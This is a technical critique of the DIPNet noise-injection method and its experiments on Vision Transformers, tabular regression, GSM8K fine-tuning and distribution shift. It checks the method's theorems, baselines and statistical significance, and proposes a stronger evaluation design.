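DIPNet adds noise to a layer's input x, so the layer computes h(x + aη) instead of h(x). η is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and a is a coefficient that is trained together with the weights. The training loss includes a penalty on the variance of the output over different draws. To make a prediction, the network averages its outputs over the noise.

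The variance penalty is closely related to the gradient penalties described earlier. For weak noise, the variance of an output f is about a²‖∇f‖². The margin of the two-feature classifier has a slope of 5, so noise with a = 0.1 gives it a variance of 0.25. Training can lower this variance by making the slope gentler, but also by shrinking a. It can also multiply a layer's input features by 10 and divide the weights that act on them by 10, which cuts the variance by a factor of 100 without changing the noise-free function. A network can therefore have a low penalty without being smooth.

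DIPNet's components appeared in earlier papers. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, added noise layers to image networks and averaged the predictions over the noise. *Parametric Noise Injection* (2018) made the noise at each layer trainable and combined it with adversarial training. *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) used learned noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. Hao and colleagues cite none of these three papers.

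The older methods were meant as defences, and their designers attacked the trained networks. Liu and colleagues report 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that reduced an unprotected network to less than 10%. They also say that the noise layers are meant to prevent strong gradient-based attacks. That is a fair description of gradient masking, so their result needs the checks used for randomized defences. Still, they tested robustness by attacking the network, which Hao and colleagues did not do in their main experiments.

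### What averaging does to a steep layer

Hao and colleagues' Theorem 1 says that averaging a layer over some noise distribution lowers its maximum slope. Let b be the largest squared slope of one of the layer's outputs. The theorem assumes that the squared slope exceeds cb, for some c below 1, only in a region of finite volume C. The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose noise that is uniform over a set of volume ζC, where ζ is a large number. The noisy input then lands in the steep region with a probability of at most 1/ζ.
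2. The squared slope, averaged over the noise, is therefore at most b/ζ + cb.
3. The squared slope of an average is never larger than the average squared slope, so the averaged output has a squared slope of at most (c + 1/ζ)b.

This works for the steep classifier from earlier, whose slope is −100 on a stretch of length 0.02 and zero elsewhere. Uniform noise between −1 and 1 spans 100 times that length, so the theorem limits the slope after averaging to 10, and the true maximum is 1. At x = 1 the margin is still 0.9975, so the radius certified by the global constant rises from 0.01 to almost 1, which is the true distance to the boundary.

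A single ReLU unit violates the assumption. The output max(0, w·x) has slope ‖w‖ wherever w·x is positive, which is half of the input space, and a half-space has infinite volume. The conclusion fails too. After averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the slope at a distance t inside the half-space is

‖w‖ Φ(t/σ).

The slope is half of ‖w‖ at the border, 84% of it at a distance of σ, and 99.9% at 3σ. It also approaches ‖w‖ under other noise distributions, because the chance that the noise carries an input out of the half-space falls to zero as t grows. The Lipschitz constant of the averaged unit is therefore still ‖w‖. A purely linear layer is a simpler counterexample, because zero-mean noise averages out and leaves the slope unchanged everywhere.

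If the theorem covered only inputs within some distance R of the border, Gaussian noise much wider than R would bring the slope close to half of ‖w‖, but it would also obscure most of the differences between the inputs. The same problem arises even where the theorem's assumption holds, because the theorem allows noise of any width, and very wide noise flattens the margin as well as the slope.

The theorem also establishes only that a suitable distribution exists. DIPNet uses Gaussian noise and learns its size during training. A wide enough Gaussian would satisfy the proof when the steep region is finite, but training is not guaranteed to produce one.

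Averaging has a larger effect on curvature, the subject of Hao and colleagues' second theorem. For a ReLU unit with a slope of 1, averaging over the noise turns the kink at zero into a bend with a curvature of at most 0.4/σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes finite curvature before averaging, but the effect is real and is consistent with the link Nguyen and colleagues found between noise and curvature.

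The benefit for a single ReLU requires averaging over the noise, but Hao and colleagues drew the noise only once per prediction in their image transformer experiments. For one fixed draw, h(x + aη) is h(x) shifted sideways, so its maximum slope and curvature are the same. Training with noise may still have led to weights that make the network smoother, but the theorems don't cover that.

### Attacks on the training pictures

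The main image experiments use the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other through attention. Hao and colleagues took three pretrained sizes, with 5.5, 21.7 and 85.8 million parameters, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. In some runs they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training pictures, and in others they altered the training pictures with FGSM at ε = 0.2. The test pictures were always clean. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

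| Training pictures | Method | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 84.71 | 89.59 | 92.46 |
| | SAM | 84.46 | 89.72 | 92.68 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 65.45 | 84.84 | 88.32 |
| | DIPNet | 85.36 | 90.06 | 92.84 |
| Gaussian noise | Ordinary | 46.31 | 75.65 | 69.13 |
| | SAM | 46.04 | 74.22 | 69.28 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 47.04 | 74.31 | 68.74 |
| | DIPNet | 51.62 | 78.21 | 69.31 |
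| FGSM | Ordinary | 20.89 | 65.64 | 70.75 |
| | SAM | 22.63 | 66.86 | 70.34 |
| | Randomized smoothing | 23.22 | 65.55 | 77.30 |
| | DIPNet | 27.19 | 69.17 | 74.17 |

The 27.19% for ViT-Tiny is its accuracy on clean images after training only on distorted ones. It is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense, because the finished network was not attacked. A network could score 100% on this test and still misclassify every image under an 8/255 attack.

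Another reason the FGSM rows are hard to interpret is that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change can reveal the label. A network that learns to use this clue does well on its training images and poorly on clean ones, which lack it. Noise inside the network could help simply by hiding the clue. This would fit the ViT-Base results, where randomized smoothing beats DIPNet by three points. Hao and colleagues say DIPNet had the higher training accuracy there, and suggest that the input noise weakened the attack and prevented overfitting.

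The randomized smoothing in this comparison is also a weak baseline. The method normally takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, but here it uses only one, so it amounts to adding noise to the input. Hao and colleagues tuned the noise on ViT-Tiny and chose a standard deviation of 0.01, at which accuracy on clean images drops by 19 points. They probably didn't tune the baseline for clean accuracy, because their search included noise ten times weaker, which should have reduced it far less.

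On unaltered pictures, DIPNet gains 0.4 to 0.7 points of accuracy over ordinary training in three comparisons. Each gain is only 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two networks' mistakes as unrelated. But DIPNet also beat ordinary training in all five comparisons on ResNets, by 0.04 to 0.96 points. If the methods were equally good, DIPNet would win all eight comparisons by chance only once in 256 times. A small gain in accuracy on unaltered pictures is therefore plausible, provided that Hao and colleagues tuned both methods with equal care.

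The gains after training on distorted pictures are larger, at up to 6.3 points. The choice of test pictures can't explain them, but differences between training runs might. When trained on noisy pictures, the ordinary ViT-Base scores 6.5 points below ViT-Small, which is a quarter of its size, although it scores 2.9 points higher when trained on clean pictures. A reversal of that size suggests that the larger network's training went wrong or varies a lot from run to run, and the results include no repeated runs that would show which.

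### The size of the learned noise

The training runs with noisy pictures include a more revealing comparison. Hao and colleagues fixed the coefficient a at several values, including the final value from a run in which training adjusted it:

| Noise coefficient a | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DIPNet noise | 46.31 | 75.65 | 69.13 |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 51.91 | 77.02 | 69.95 |
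| Fixed at 1.0 | 48.94 | 75.97 | 67.23 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 47.44 | 75.24 | 65.93 |
| Fixed at the learned value | 45.24 | 72.29 | 64.82 |
| Learned | 51.62 | 78.21 | 69.31 |

A network does much better when its noise grows to the learned value during training than when it has that much noise from the start. The last two rows should be similar if the benefit came from averaging over the right amount of noise. A gradual increase may let the network learn from nearly clean features first, or give it time to enlarge its features so that the noise matters less. Hao and colleagues see the result as an advantage of learning the coefficient, but a fixed value of 0.5 does slightly better on two of the three networks.

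The learned values are 1.4121, −1.4141 and 1.4141, and the sign makes no difference because the noise is symmetric. All three are within 0.2% of √2 in magnitude, even though the networks differ in size by a factor of 16. This suggests that something in the training objective or the code, rather than the images, determines the noise level.

Noise in every layer isn't always best either. ViT-Base scored 71.78% with noise in only the first two layers and 69.31% with noise in all of them.

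### Attacks on small networks

Hao and colleagues report errors under attack for small networks that predict a number from a table of measurements, such as a pollutant level from sensor readings. They compared DIPNet with ordinary training on four data sets, using three network sizes and three ways of dividing the data. DIPNet had a lower error in all 36 comparisons on unaltered inputs and in 34 of 36 under attack.

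Some of the differences are large. In one air-quality comparison, DIPNet reduced the squared error under attack from 24.0 to 11.1. But the same network's error on unaltered inputs was 0.082, so the attack still increased its error by a factor of about 135. If the targets have a variance of about 1, as is common, always predicting their average would give an error of about 1, which is lower than either network's error under attack.

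These experiments come closest to a real test of robustness, but the networks are tiny, and the strength of the attack is unknown because the notes to these results don't include its type or budget. Because DIPNet is random, part of its advantage may come from gradient masking.

### Mathematics problems

For the reasoning experiments, Hao and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's weights as they are and trains small matrices added to them. They trained for a single epoch, that is, one pass through the data. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, and the following figures count an answer as correct if the right number can be found in it:

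| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 74.00% | 29.49% | 41.55% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.45% | 32.68% | 42.00% |
| SAM | 74.22% | 31.84% | 39.65% |
| Randomized smoothing | 75.59% | 33.06% | 41.24% |
| DIPNet | 75.66% | 35.56% | 42.08% |
| DIPNet's lead over ordinary fine-tuning, in points | 1.21 | 2.88 | 0.08 |
| The same lead, in problems | 16 | 38 | 1 |
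| Standard error of the lead, in points | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

A score p on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves half of 164 programming problems, which has a standard error of 4 points. For the GSM8K scores above, the standard error is 1.2 to 1.4 points. The last row combines the standard errors of two such scores, assuming the models' mistakes are unrelated. None of the leads is as large as two combined standard errors. On Qwen, DIPNet beats randomized smoothing by only one problem.

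The last row overstates the uncertainty in the lead, though, because both models answered the same problems. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting point will agree on most problems, and only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong add uncertainty to the lead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose the two Llama models differ on 200 problems, with DIPNet right on 119 and the other model right on 81. The standard error of the lead is then about √200, or 14 problems, so a lead of 38 is 2.7 standard errors. If they differed on 500 problems, the same lead would be only 1.7 standard errors.

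The Llama gain exceeds two standard errors if the models' results differ on fewer than about 360 problems, which is quite possible. The Qwen gain does so only if they differ on fewer than 64, which seems unlikely for models that each fail on more than 300 problems. The Gemma gain is a single problem. We can't say more without the answers to individual problems.

Hao and colleagues used one fixed seed for fine-tuning, so none of this accounts for randomness in that step. Training on the problems in a different order might change a score by as much as DIPNet does. They also picked the best of several settings for SAM and randomized smoothing, which makes these baselines look slightly better than they are and biases the comparison against DIPNet.

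A stricter score accepts only answers in the prescribed form. By this measure, DIPNet's lead grows to 39 problems on Qwen and 46 on Llama, and disappears on Gemma. Hao and colleagues take this as evidence that the method also helps models adapt to answer formats. On Qwen, DIPNet gets the right number on only 16 more problems, so more than half of its lead on the stricter score comes from formatting, which is useful but doesn't show better mathematical ability.

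Hao and colleagues hypothesized that DIPNet would give language models smoother internal representations. They didn't measure the slope or curvature of any trained model, so even a reliable gain on Llama wouldn't show that smoothness caused it.

### Weather and ships

The distribution-shift experiments again use small networks on tables of numbers. In the main one, the network predicts air temperature from weather measurements, and the shifted test data come from conditions that are absent from the training data. Hao and colleagues compare DIPNet only with ordinary training. These are the mean squared errors on the shifted data, in thousandths:

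| Share of training data | 2 layers of 100: ordinary | DIPNet | 4 layers of 100: ordinary | DIPNet | 4 layers of 400: ordinary | DIPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.0 | 56.2 | 64.7 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 54.7 |
| 66% | 89.8 | 55.8 | 72.3 | 55.2 | 82.2 | 56.9 |
| 33% | 74.1 | 51.9 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 66.2 | 62.7 |

DIPNet lowers the error by 5% to 38% on the shifted data and by 1% to 6% on familiar data, so the gain under shift is more than a side effect of a generally better model. This is the most encouraging result in the study, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The ordinary network with four layers of 100 units does better with a third of the data than with all of it. Its errors vary by 12.4 across the three rows, slightly more than the 11.9 that DIPNet gains over it with all the data.

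Hao and colleagues also chose between models using some shifted data, which came from different conditions than the test data. They did this for both methods, but it gives more benefit to a method with additional settings to tune.

Their experiments on the power consumption of cargo ships avoid this problem, because they made their choices on familiar data alone. For real ships and the largest network, DIPNet lowered the error on shifted data by 38% with all the training data, 44% with 66% of it and 31% with 33% of it, a substantial and fairly steady improvement. But small networks trained on limited data often benefit from any kind of regularization. Without a comparison to weight decay or to noise at the input alone, the result doesn't show that DIPNet's design or its smoothness is responsible. It is also weak evidence about photographs, where training with noise helped with blur and hurt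 with fog.

### A design that would test the claim

All these results come from the group that designed DIPNet. A better test would compare ordinary training, input noise, DIPNet, a gradient penalty and adversarial training on the same architecture and data, with several random seeds and equal tuning for each method. Predictions should be averaged over enough draws that adding more doesn't change the accuracy.

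Researchers should then attack the test images at a standard budget such as 8/255, averaging the gradients over the noise, and check the result with gradient-free attacks. They should also measure the averaged network's margin and slope across perturbations within that budget. If DIPNet raised robust accuracy without raising the ratio of margin to slope, smoothness would be a poor explanation for the gain. For distribution shift, they could test on newly collected photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, and tune every method only on data from the original distribution.

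GSM8K is too small to reliably detect a difference like the one on Qwen. If two models disagree on 10% of problems and the true gain is 1.21 points, a test needs about 5,400 problems, four times as many as the GSM8K test set has, for an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level. Sampling several answers to each problem would reduce this number, since *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that averaging over them can make much smaller differences detectable. Repeated fine-tuning runs would still be necessary, because more answers from one model don't measure how much results vary between runs.
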